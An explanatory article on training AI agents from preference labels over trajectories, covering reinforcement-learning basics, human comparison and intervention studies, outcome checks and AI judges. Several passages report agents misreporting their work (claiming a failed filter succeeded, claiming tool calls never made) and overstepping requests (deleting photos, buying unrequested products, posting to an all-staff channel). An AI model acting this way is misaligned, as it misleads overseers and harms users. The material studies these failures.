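# Training agents on preferred and rejected trajectories

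## Agents, trajectories and the difficulty of stating what we want

Training on preferred and rejected trajectories teaches an AI agent from judgements about how its runs went. An agent is a system that acts over many steps, such as a program playing a video game, a robot arm, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did in one run. A person or a program marks the better of two trajectories, and training then makes the agent more likely to produce runs like it. The method suits tasks where people can tell a good run from a bad one but cannot write a rule for scoring runs, and perhaps cannot do the task themselves.

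Suppose a user tells a language-model agent, "free up 5 GB on my laptop". In one run, the agent lists the folder sizes, asks the user about the photo archive, and then deletes cached files, which programs can rebuild. In another, it lists the folder sizes, deletes the photo archive and reports success. Both runs free 5 GB, but only the first, which keeps the photos, does what the user meant. The first run is the positive trajectory and the second is the negative one. A preference label records that a judge preferred the positive run.

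### The parts of a run

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on the subject, describes an agent that receives an observation at each step and chooses an action. The environment (everything outside the agent) may change in response. The state is a complete description of the environment, while an observation may leave things out. On the laptop, the state includes whether a second copy of the photos exists on another disk, which an observation such as a list of folder sizes does not show.

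The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In current agents the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

What counts as one action depends on the system. It may be a button press in a game or a set of motor commands for a robot. For language-model agents, *Agent Lightning* (2025), a paper on a framework for training them, defines an action as all the text the model writes in a single call. A paragraph of reasoning that ends in a delete command is therefore one action.

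A reward is a number attached to a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r_t$$

Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The agent tries different actions, and the algorithm makes those that led to high returns more likely and the others less likely. This procedure does not check whether the rewards match what anyone wanted. If the laptop agent earns one point for ending with 5 GB more free space, the positive and negative trajectories both have a return of one.

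Imitation training uses recordings of good trajectories instead of rewards, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions more probable. Researchers also call it behaviour cloning or, for language models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) defines it as maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, and describes it as the standard approach when expert demonstrations are available.

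### How likely is a trajectory?

A trajectory is partly the agent's doing and partly the environment's, and its probability separates the two. Let the run start in state s₀, which the environment draws from a starting distribution ρ₀, and let it last T steps. Then

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Each step contributes two factors, the probability π(aₜ | sₜ) that the agent chooses the action it chose and the probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) that the environment responds as it did. A language-model agent sees only observations, so its choice depends on the history hₜ, which contains every earlier observation and action and the latest observation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses π(aₜ | hₜ) in place of π(aₜ | sₜ).

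The environment's factors are usually unknown. Nobody can write down the probability that a particular user answers "keep the photos" to a particular question. For many purposes this does not matter, because those factors are the same whichever agent is acting. Take one trajectory and ask how much more probable it is under a new policy π′ than under an old policy π. The starting distribution and the environment's responses cancel, and what remains is

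$$\frac{P(\tau \mid \pi')}{P(\tau \mid \pi)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Suppose the old policy gives probability 0.9 to listing the folder sizes, 0.2 to asking about the photos, and 0.8 to deleting the caches once the user has replied. The product is 0.144. If training raises the probability of asking about the photos to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the product becomes 0.432. The positive trajectory is now three times as probable, and calculating this increase doesn't require a model of the user.

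The same separation makes imitation training simple to carry out. The logarithm of the trajectory's probability is a sum in which only the terms log π(aₜ | hₜ) depend on the agent's parameters. Training therefore makes a good trajectory more probable by raising the log-probabilities of its actions.

Ratios of this kind can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an agent becomes 10% more likely to take the recorded action at each of 50 steps, the whole trajectory becomes about 117 times as probable. Liu and colleagues argue that this growth makes reweighting old logs impractical for estimating how well a new agent would do over many turns.

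### Why rewards and demonstrations fall short

It is hard to write a reward for the laptop request because each attempt covers only the failures its author thought of. A reward for free disk space cannot distinguish the two runs. A penalty for deleting photos can, but it also punishes the agent when the user wants the old photos gone, and it doesn't protect a half-finished thesis in the downloads folder. A reward for asking questions favours an agent that asks about every file.

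The same problem is harder with robots, because the reward has to be computed from sensor data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They warn that a simple reward function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the people who wrote the function.

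Even a designer who can list everything that matters still has to invent a number for each item. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of medical treatment whose reward function scored the death of a patient at −60. It is unclear why the score should be −60 rather than −600. The paper also gives the example of robot football, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is difficult to say by how much. The numbers matter because they determine how much of one thing the algorithm will give up to get more of another.

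Demonstrations avoid the need to choose numbers, but they have other problems. Imitation training has worked well in some cases. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker, each labelled with the direction the hiker walked. But when an imitator makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation the demonstrator never met, where the recordings offer no guidance and another mistake is more likely, so the errors compound. One remedy is to collect new demonstrations in the situations the imitator actually reaches, but this requires even more work from the demonstrator.

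Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains the agent on it. The resulting policies are often more robust because the agent practises in the environment. But this approach still requires demonstrations, which nobody can provide for some tasks. For example, a person has no natural way to move a robot with many joints arranged unlike a human's.

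Judging how well a task is done takes less skill than doing it. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who can give professional athletes useful feedback without being able to play at their level. An earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), describes an experiment that gives the analogy some support. Human trainers rated an agent's actions and also tried the task themselves, and the agent ended up better at it than they were. The trainers scored single actions as they watched and did not compare runs, so the result is evidence about judging in general more than about preference labels.

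To recognize the better of two laptop runs, a judge needs the record of the steps, because the free space at the end of each run gives no grounds for preferring either. Two runs may also be too alike to rank, or good in different ways, as when one agent frees 5 GB after asking six questions and another frees 4 GB after asking none. Fürnkranz and colleagues allow for this by letting some pairs of trajectories stand as incomparable. One can then no longer rank policies by their average return, because there is no number to average, and has to compare whole distributions of trajectories instead.

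### Learning from rankings, 2011 to 2014

The early work came from robotics, particularly swarm robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag considered an expert who wants a group of small robots to achieve something together. The expert cannot act out one robot's part and usually does not know what a single robot should do, but can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

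The method repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones, the algorithm fits a scoring function to the rankings, and the robot searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from those already shown. To describe a run without hand-built measurements, the algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time the robot spent in each. The score is a weighted sum of those fractions. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a version that used the expert's rankings directly, without learning a score. The learned score reduced the number of demonstrations by filtering out unpromising policies before the expert saw them.

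A year later, in *APRIL*, the same group (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) asked the expert only whether each new run was better than the best one so far. They also chose each run for how much the expert's answer was likely to help. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of starting with a good demonstration, on two standard simulations: driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a cancer patient. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after about seven rounds on the hill and two on the doses. APRIL caught up after 15 rounds in both.

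Watching complete runs is tiring. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also from 2012, used short ones instead. An expert saw two runs from the same starting state and picked the one closer to the intended behaviour. In the hill-driving task, each run lasted only ten steps, and 50 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because the runs in a random pair tended to look nearly identical. Careful selection helped only slightly on a bicycle-balancing task and a gymnastic robot. The method also assumes a simulator that can start two runs from the same state. This is easy to arrange for a toy car, but harder on a laptop, where photos deleted in one run would have to be restored before the next.

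In all three papers the "expert" was a program. In the maze it preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and in the cancer simulation the run with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. These experiments show that a few dozen comparisons can be enough to train a simple policy, but they do not test whether people find the comparisons easy or answer them consistently.

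Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) studied unreliable judges in *Programming by Feedback*, though their judges were still largely simulated. They ordered existing methods from most to least demanding for the user: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. Their own algorithm asks the user only to rank attempts, and it estimates how often the user errs. In a grid-world test, when the algorithm underestimated the simulated user's competence, it learned more slowly and kept presenting poor runs that were hard to tell apart, so the user made more mistakes. They also trained a Nao humanoid robot to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. This took 10 interactions when the task had 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20.

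An expert may dislike a run because of one fragment of it, an unsolved difficulty that the papers from Akrour's group return to. The negative laptop trajectory begins sensibly, by listing folder sizes, and a label on the whole run does not show that the deletion was the step that spoiled it.

### Larger agents

These methods needed either small problems or compact descriptions of behaviour. Deep learning removed much of that restriction from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. From 2024, researchers extended the approach to language-model agents. Some used trajectory-level DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of whole runs.

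Chatbots had already learned from preferences, but in a simpler setting. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats that training as a single-step decision problem in which the model reads a prompt, writes an answer, and stops. An agent with tools acts many times, seeing only part of its surroundings, and each action changes the situation it faces next. For example, once the laptop agent has deleted the photo archive, it is too late to ask whether to keep it.

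## Preference labels that come from people

People usually give preference labels by comparing two runs, or clips from them, and choosing the better one. They can also declare a tie, say that the two cannot be compared, rank several runs, or mark a single run good or bad. Some people instead reveal a preference by taking control from the agent. These methods differ in how much of the person's time they take and how much the agent can learn from each label.

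### What one answer can carry

A choice between two runs carries at most one bit of information, because there are only two possible answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes ties as a third answer in its definition of comparisons, which raises the limit to about 1.6 bits. A tie is different from a refusal to compare. Suppose one run frees 5 GB after six questions and another frees 4 GB after none. If the user calls this a tie, the extra 1 GB is worth about six questions to them. If the user says the runs cannot be compared, how they weigh space against questions remains unknown.

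Longer rankings provide more information. Six runs can be ordered in 720 ways, so a full ranking can provide up to 9.5 bits and settles which run is preferred in all 15 pairs, but the person has to keep six runs in mind. Picking only the best and worst of the six is easier and still settles nine pairs. These figures are upper limits, and the agent learns almost nothing from a comparison whose answer was obvious beforehand.

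None of these answers shows whether any of the runs was good. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person shown two poor runs can prefer one but cannot add that both are bad. They ask for a rating of one clip at a time instead, on a scale with as few as two classes. To learn from the ratings, they train a model to give each clip σ a score R̃(σ) between 0 and 1, and divide that range into classes with boundaries R̄₀, R̄₁ and so on. The modelled probability that the person puts the clip in class i is

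$$Q_\sigma(i) \propto \exp\left[-k\,(\tilde R(\sigma)-\bar R_i)(\tilde R(\sigma)-\bar R_{i+1})\right]$$

A class is the most probable one when the score lies between its two boundaries, because the product of the two brackets is negative only in that range. The constant k reflects how noisy the ratings are. The method places the boundaries so that each class receives as many clips as the person put in it, which accounts for some raters being harsher than others.

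White and colleagues then compared the two formats with 20 people who had not seen the tasks before. Each person trained a simulated robot twice, for 30 minutes with good-or-bad ratings and for 30 minutes with comparisons, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They still got through more clips per minute when comparing, because each comparison involves two clips. Since both formats allowed two possible answers, the higher number of ratings could provide more information in the same time.

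The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, in the two tasks that had a standard score. In a questionnaire, participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, but they liked the two methods equally. The groups were small, with seven people on each scored task, and one person's ratings produced a robot that did very badly.

Ratings have their own weaknesses. The learner treats clips in the same class as equally good, however different they are. Most of the clips can also end up in one class, and a tired rater's standards may drift. A finer scale helps only up to a point. When one of the researchers rated clips on scales of two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to find roughly good behaviour quickly, then refining it with comparisons.

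### How consistent are people?

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, watched how people make these choices. Twelve participants each compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin, then explained their choices while watching a recording of the session. All of them gave safety or efficiency as their first concern. They had trouble turning that concern into a fixed standard because they did not know at the start what the robot could do. One participant thought knocking a can over was a serious failure because the robot probably couldn't pick it up afterward. He changed his mind after seeing the robot push a can down and then grasp it, so his later labels followed a different rule from his earlier ones.

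Participants also overlooked details and grew tired. Lyu and colleagues built an interface to help. It marks the important frames in each video, highlights unusual features of a run, starts with pairs that differ in many ways, and warns people when their attention seems to slip. In their test, 42 people each labelled 105 pairs with either the new interface or a plain one. People with the new interface labelled more consistently and noticed more, without a significant rise in mental effort, but they took longer. Some of the inconsistency in human labels therefore comes from how the runs are shown, so a designer can reduce it without changing the learning algorithm.

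Clip length affects both how long a pair takes to label and what the label means. Participants in White and colleagues' study compared clips of one to two seconds and took about seven seconds per pair. Those in Lyu and colleagues' first study compared complete pick-and-place runs and took about 26 seconds. The tasks also differed, so the difference in time can't be attributed to length alone.

A label on a short clip also narrows down which actions the person liked or disliked, but the clip may leave out what makes those actions right or wrong. A clip of the laptop agent deleting the photo archive looks the same whether or not the user agreed to the deletion a minute earlier. Short clips are also more likely to be nearly identical, as Wilson and colleagues found with random pairs of ten-step runs. In White and colleagues' running task, comparing two clips took more than twice as long as rating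 one, mainly because the clips were so similar.

### Taking over as a preference

A person supervising a robot or a self-driving car may step in when it is about to make a mistake. Stepping in shows that the person prefers their own action to the one the agent was going to take, so it provides a comparison without anyone having to ask for one.

A correction always starts from the same state as the behaviour it replaces, which limits what it can show about the person's reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Each preference then rules out the weights under which the rejected run would score higher. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of possible comparisons rules out more weights than the full set of possible corrections, because comparisons can also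 pair runs with different starting points. The proof does not cover which method teaches more from a few examples, and corrections have the practical advantage of occurring where the agent is going wrong.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use each intervention to teach the agent about several situations at once. Their method works as follows in a driving simulator:

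1. The agent proposes an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. A prediction model repeats that action for ten steps, or one second, and shows the resulting path on the screen.
2. The person watches the path. If it leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over for the next ten steps.
3. At each of those steps, the algorithm stores the person's action for imitation training. It also asks the agent's policy what it would have done, and predicts the next few states that this action would have led to.
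4. For the current state and each of the next L predicted states, the algorithm records that the person's action is better than the agent's. With L = 4, one step of human driving produces five preference pairs.

The person never visited the predicted states or chose an action there. Cai and colleagues assume that a correction that is right now would still be better than the agent's action a few steps later. The policy π is then trained to minimize

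$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\big]$$

where a_h is the person's action, a_n is the agent's, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The first term makes the person's action more probable than the agent's in the current and predicted states s̃. The second is ordinary imitation in the states s where the person acted. The pairs here consist of single actions, although they come from a judgement about a predicted path.

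The choice of L involves a trade-off. If L is too small, the training data contain few of the dangerous states that the agent would reach on its own. If it is too large, the borrowed correction no longer fits: a gentle turn that avoids a parked car from a distance is not enough from a metre away. Cai and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall relative to the person is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}$$

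Here ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how badly the borrowed corrections fit, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits. Raising L reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving task, the agent learned fastest with L = 4.

Five university students with driving licences took part in the driving experiment, in which a simulated car had to reach a destination through heavy traffic. Cai and colleagues compared their method with eight others, including plain imitation, which never reached the destination even after training on 20,000 recorded steps of human driving. The strongest of these was Proxy Value Propagation, which learns from interventions to avoid behaviour that would lead to more of them. Cai and colleagues also repeated the driving test with a trained neural network in place of the human supervisor, and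 used such networks for two simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the number of steps the supervisor controlled.

| Task and supervisor | Supervisor alone | Proxy Value Propagation | Predictive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, people | 95% | 46% (4,900) | 76% (2,900) |
| Driving, neural network | 83% | 56% (2,500) | 80% (1,200) |
| Wiping a table, neural network | 84% | 58% (2,300) | 80% (200) |
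| Fitting a ring over a peg, neural network | 60% | 35% (49,000) | 51% (48,000) |

The method saved the supervisor a lot of work in the wiping task but almost none in the ring-fitting task. In further driving tests with the neural supervisor, training by imitation alone, without the preference pairs, cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. Imitating the borrowed corrections in the predicted states, without the rejected actions, gave 36%. A borrowed correction is a useful example of something better than the agent's planned action, but it is evidently a poor action to copy exactly. All the experiments were in simulation, and the method assumes that the supervisor always knows the right correction.

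### What the moments before a takeover show

The timing of an intervention is also informative. If a person lets the laptop agent list the folder sizes but stops it just as it opens the photo archive, they have presumably become less happy with it between those two steps. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) investigated whether a model can learn from this timing.

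Each correction has three parts: what the robot did before the person stopped it, what it had planned to do next, and what the person made it do instead. Wang and Fitzgerald turned these into preference pairs in several ways. For the behaviour after the intervention, they compared the whole corrected path with the whole planned path in one version. In another, they stretched both paths to 30 points and compared them point by point. For the behaviour before the intervention, they assumed in one version that it got steadily worse, so that each moment was better than the next. In another, they assumed that it improved up to a peak, whose position they estimated, and then got worse.

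From these pairs Wang and Fitzgerald trained value functions, which score how good each moment is in the person's eyes. The data were 876 corrections from an earlier study in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm moving objects. Since nobody can observe a person's true values, the researchers tested the functions on two related tasks. In the first, a model had to infer where on the table the person wanted the arm to go. In the second, it had to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. These were the errors when the researchers were choosing between designs:

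| Pairs used for training | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path over planned path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Each earlier moment over the next, steadily worsening | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Neighbouring moments, improving and then worsening | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The goal error measures the distance between probability distributions, with zero a perfect match. Point-by-point comparison produced about a tenth of the error that comparing whole paths did. Before the takeover, comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing all pairs. This suggests that a takeover is better evidence of a recent decline than of a complete ranking of all earlier moments.

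Wang and Fitzgerald's final model used one value function for when people intervened and another for how they corrected the robot. It did well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single function on either. It significantly outperformed a baseline adapted from MILE, a method that also models the decision to intervene and the correction. Its performance held up on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

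Wang and Fitzgerald trained on the true goal of each task as well as the corrections, so their goal results do not come from preferences alone. They also did not use the learned values to train a robot, so it is unknown whether those values would produce behaviour that people need to correct less often.

### Asking for a change in words

A person who dislikes a run can often say what should change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people watched one run and typed a remark such as "move faster" or "move farther from the stove".

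The robot first has to learn what remarks like "move faster" mean. Yang and colleagues trained a model on pairs of runs, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. The model represents every run and every sentence as a list of numbers. Adding the list for "move faster" to the list for a run shifts it towards the lists for faster runs. When a person makes a remark about a run, the algorithm adds the remark's list to the run's. The result represents an imaginary run with the requested change, and the algorithm records a preference for it over the real one.

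The person chose this change over any other they could have asked for, so it probably matters more. The algorithm therefore also ranks the imaginary run above versions altered by other remarks, which yields several preference pairs from one short sentence.

Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 remarks in one session and 20 ordinary comparisons in another, with half starting with remarks and half with comparisons. Remarks took 11.3% less time on average, including typing, because people did not have to watch a second run. People also rated the robot's top-ranked runs higher when it had learned from remarks, and remarks scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey. Nine of the ten called remarks time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for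 remarks.

In a follow-up with ten people, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, had the algorithm choose which run to show next instead of picking at random. Survey scores rose by about 8%, but the improvement in the robot's rated behaviour was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 runs to choose from, which left little room to improve on random selection. The training sentences for the real robot covered only its speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon, so it might not be able to interpret a remark about an object that was not in the training data.

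### Letting a language model interpret the choice

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons by using a language model's existing knowledge. Its method, In-Context Preference Learning, gives the model a task description and the simulator's code, and the model writes six reward functions as computer programs. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each one. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the two corresponding programs, with records of how earlier rewards changed during training, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. The whole process amounts to 49 pairwise comparisons.

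Yu and colleagues first tested this on nine simulated robot tasks, with a program standing in for the person. They compared it with three methods that learn a reward model from scratch. On a task with a robot hand, ICPL scored 13.2 after 49 comparisons, while the best of the three scored 0.32 after 15,000. Most of this difference came from the language model's prior knowledge, since the best of its reward functions scored 9.5 with no feedback, and preferences raised that to 13.2. These scores come from the best of many candidates over repeated runs, so a typical run would score lower.

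Five volunteers then replaced the program on five of the tasks. Their choices improved scores by 18% on average over the version without feedback, compared with 27% for the program's choices. On two of the tasks, the improvement was only about 1%. Yu and colleagues left out a task with a robot dog because people could not tell from the videos whether the dog was following its commands.

Two more volunteers worked on a task with no obvious score, making a simulated humanoid jump like a person. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes one trial. Many of the first agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got them into the air but looked odd. In the first round, the volunteer rejected this and chose an agent that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body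 before it jumped. Seventeen of 20 other people preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback. The main inconvenience was waiting several hours between rounds while new agents trained.

The volunteer's first choice is hard to interpret without the reason for it. The label recorded only that an agent on the ground was better than one in the air, which could equally mean that the volunteer preferred staying on the ground or using both legs. The language model could discount a preference for staying on the ground because it had information that the task was to jump. A reward model trained from scratch would need further comparisons to rule it out. The 2024 paper suggests letting people explain their choices in words. In the laptop example, a preference for the first run could mean that the user wants to keep the photos or wants to be asked before anything is deleted. The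 difference matters when the user has some photos that can be deleted.

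## Preference labels that come from outcome checks and AI judges

Most preference labels for language-model agents no longer come from people, because checking an agent's work takes too long. A person can compare two short clips of a simulated robot in a few seconds, but reviewers in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) took an average of 15 minutes to check each recording of a desktop task. They checked 850 recordings, which typically ran to more than 100 steps.

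Live training adds to the problem because the agent keeps producing new runs that need labels. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* that researchers have usually avoided the problem with a "scripted teacher", a program that compares runs using a reward function written for the task. But anyone with a good reward function doesn't need preference labels. Developers of language-model agents instead use a program to check the final result, pair an expert's run with the agent's failed attempt, or have another language model judge the runs.

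### Checking the result

An outcome check is a program that tests the state of the environment when a run ends. It may test whether a database contains the right record, or whether the agent's answer matches a stored one. If one run passes and another fails at the same task, the two form a preference pair without anyone having to read them.

Both laptop runs pass a free-space check, so the check produces no preference between them. If training rewards every run that passes, it reinforces deleting the photos as much as asking about them.

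In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents commit violations in successful runs on τ-bench, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. In this test, simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or return goods, and the score depends mainly on the final state of the company's database. GPT-5 read the full transcripts of successful runs and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the agent and the setting.

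Some violations matter much less than others. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score broke at least one procedural rule. But the most common violation across all runs was messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which does not necessarily affect the customer.

Outcome checks also fail good runs. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' own checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, although the experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave this answer in a full sentence. An error like this can cause the better run in a pair to be labeled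 as the rejected one.

Some developers score the process separately from the outcome. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall gets full marks for process and none for outcome. Scoring the process requires a person or an AI judge to read the run.

### Pairing the agent with an expert

When expert runs are available, runs can be labeled by their source. ETO, a 2024 method for training language-model agents, uses the expert's run as the positive trajectory and the agent's failed attempt at the same task as the negative one. Nobody has to compare the two runs, but something still has to determine that the agent's attempt failed. If the free-space check is used for this, a run that deletes the photos counts as a success and is never paired with the expert's run as a negative example.

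SPIN, another method from 2024, treats human demonstrations as preferred and the model's own outputs as rejected, whether or not those outputs failed. It would therefore reject the run with the deletion, but it would also reject sound runs once the agent had become good at the task.

*AgentHorizon* obtains negative trajectories without any failed runs. Annotators wrote two closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings pairs each instruction with a competent run of the wrong task. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing, colouring and exporting a pentagon.

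### What an AI judge needs to see

An AI judge is a language model that receives the user's request, a record of the run and instructions for judging it. Some judges receive only the agent's final reply. In both laptop runs, that reply could be "I freed 5 GB", and it would be true.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what difference the rest of the record makes. He built a simulated customer-support desk with a script that handles every request correctly, then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step in a correct run. In some, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

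Two hundred of these faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs.

The judge was much worse at checking the agent's reply to the customer. It flagged only 18% of cases where the reply contained an invented promise. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged nearly every run, correct or not. Mohammadi planted these faults one at a time in a simple environment, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the judge would detect an agent's natural mistakes.

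### How accurate are the judges?

*AgentRewardBench* tested 12 AI judges, built on models of the time such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on its expert-labelled runs. None reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. Judges often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter but then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run.

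The judges had particular trouble with side effects, such as buying products that the user had not asked for. Deleting the photo archive is also a side effect. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the same runs. Their F1, a score that combines precision with the share of cases found, was 84% to 90% for needless repetition but only 27% to 34% for side effects. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so the scores for side effects are rough estimates.

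Judges based on models from 2026 do better overall. The table shows how four of them did on the hardest part of *AgentHorizon*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
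| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

With the tools, a judge can search the record and open the screenshots it chooses instead of receiving the whole run at once. The tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 7 on 528 items that the researchers chose because three other models often misjudged them. On the easier items, GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6%.

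Judges still identified side effects less often than any other failure. In one recording, the person finishes a project update, then posts it to an all-staff channel without being instructed to. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the run as a pass, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Judges agree with people more often when the questions are narrow. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 applied a list of specific criteria to an agent's work on 50 tasks and matched human judgements on 96% of 941 decisions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra matched human judgements on about 89% to 93% of criteria for computer-use runs. The tasks differ from those in *AgentHorizon*, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap in agreement. A criterion such as "the agent asked before deleting personal files" specifies what the judge should check, but someone has to think of it in advance, as with a hand-written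 reward.

### Choosing the better of two runs

All these tests involve judging one run at a time. Preference training requires knowing which of two runs is better, even when both are flawed. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench to test this kind of comparison. It has 1,171 pairs of runs, and both runs in each pair respond to the same user with the same tools.

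| Type of task | Pairs | Common fault in the rejected run | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with several tools | 484 | Repeats calls or leaves part of the task undone | 0.71 |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | Repeats a failed call unchanged | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | Claims to have used a tool it never called | 0.81 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | Carries out the request | 0.86 |

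About 70% of the runs are natural, produced by several models attempting the same tasks under different settings. For another 22%, a language model took a high-scoring run and introduced one fault into the agent's text, such as ignoring a changed budget, while keeping the original tool calls and results. Programs made the remaining 8% by inserting standard faults, such as an arithmetic mistake. In most categories, the preferred and rejected runs have nearly the same average length, which stops a judge from doing well just by favouring longer or shorter runs.

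The labels come from AI judges. A panel scored each run from 1 to 5, and runs with large disagreements got a further review. Wang and colleagues then paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones and kept a pair only if another judge, comparing the two directly, also preferred the higher-scoring run.

Two annotators independently compared the runs in 291 pairs to check whether people find the choices clear. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. If the annotators would agree half the time by chance, the kappa values in the table mean that they chose the same run in roughly 86% to 93% of pairs. Even when they agree with each other, they could both disagree with the AI label.

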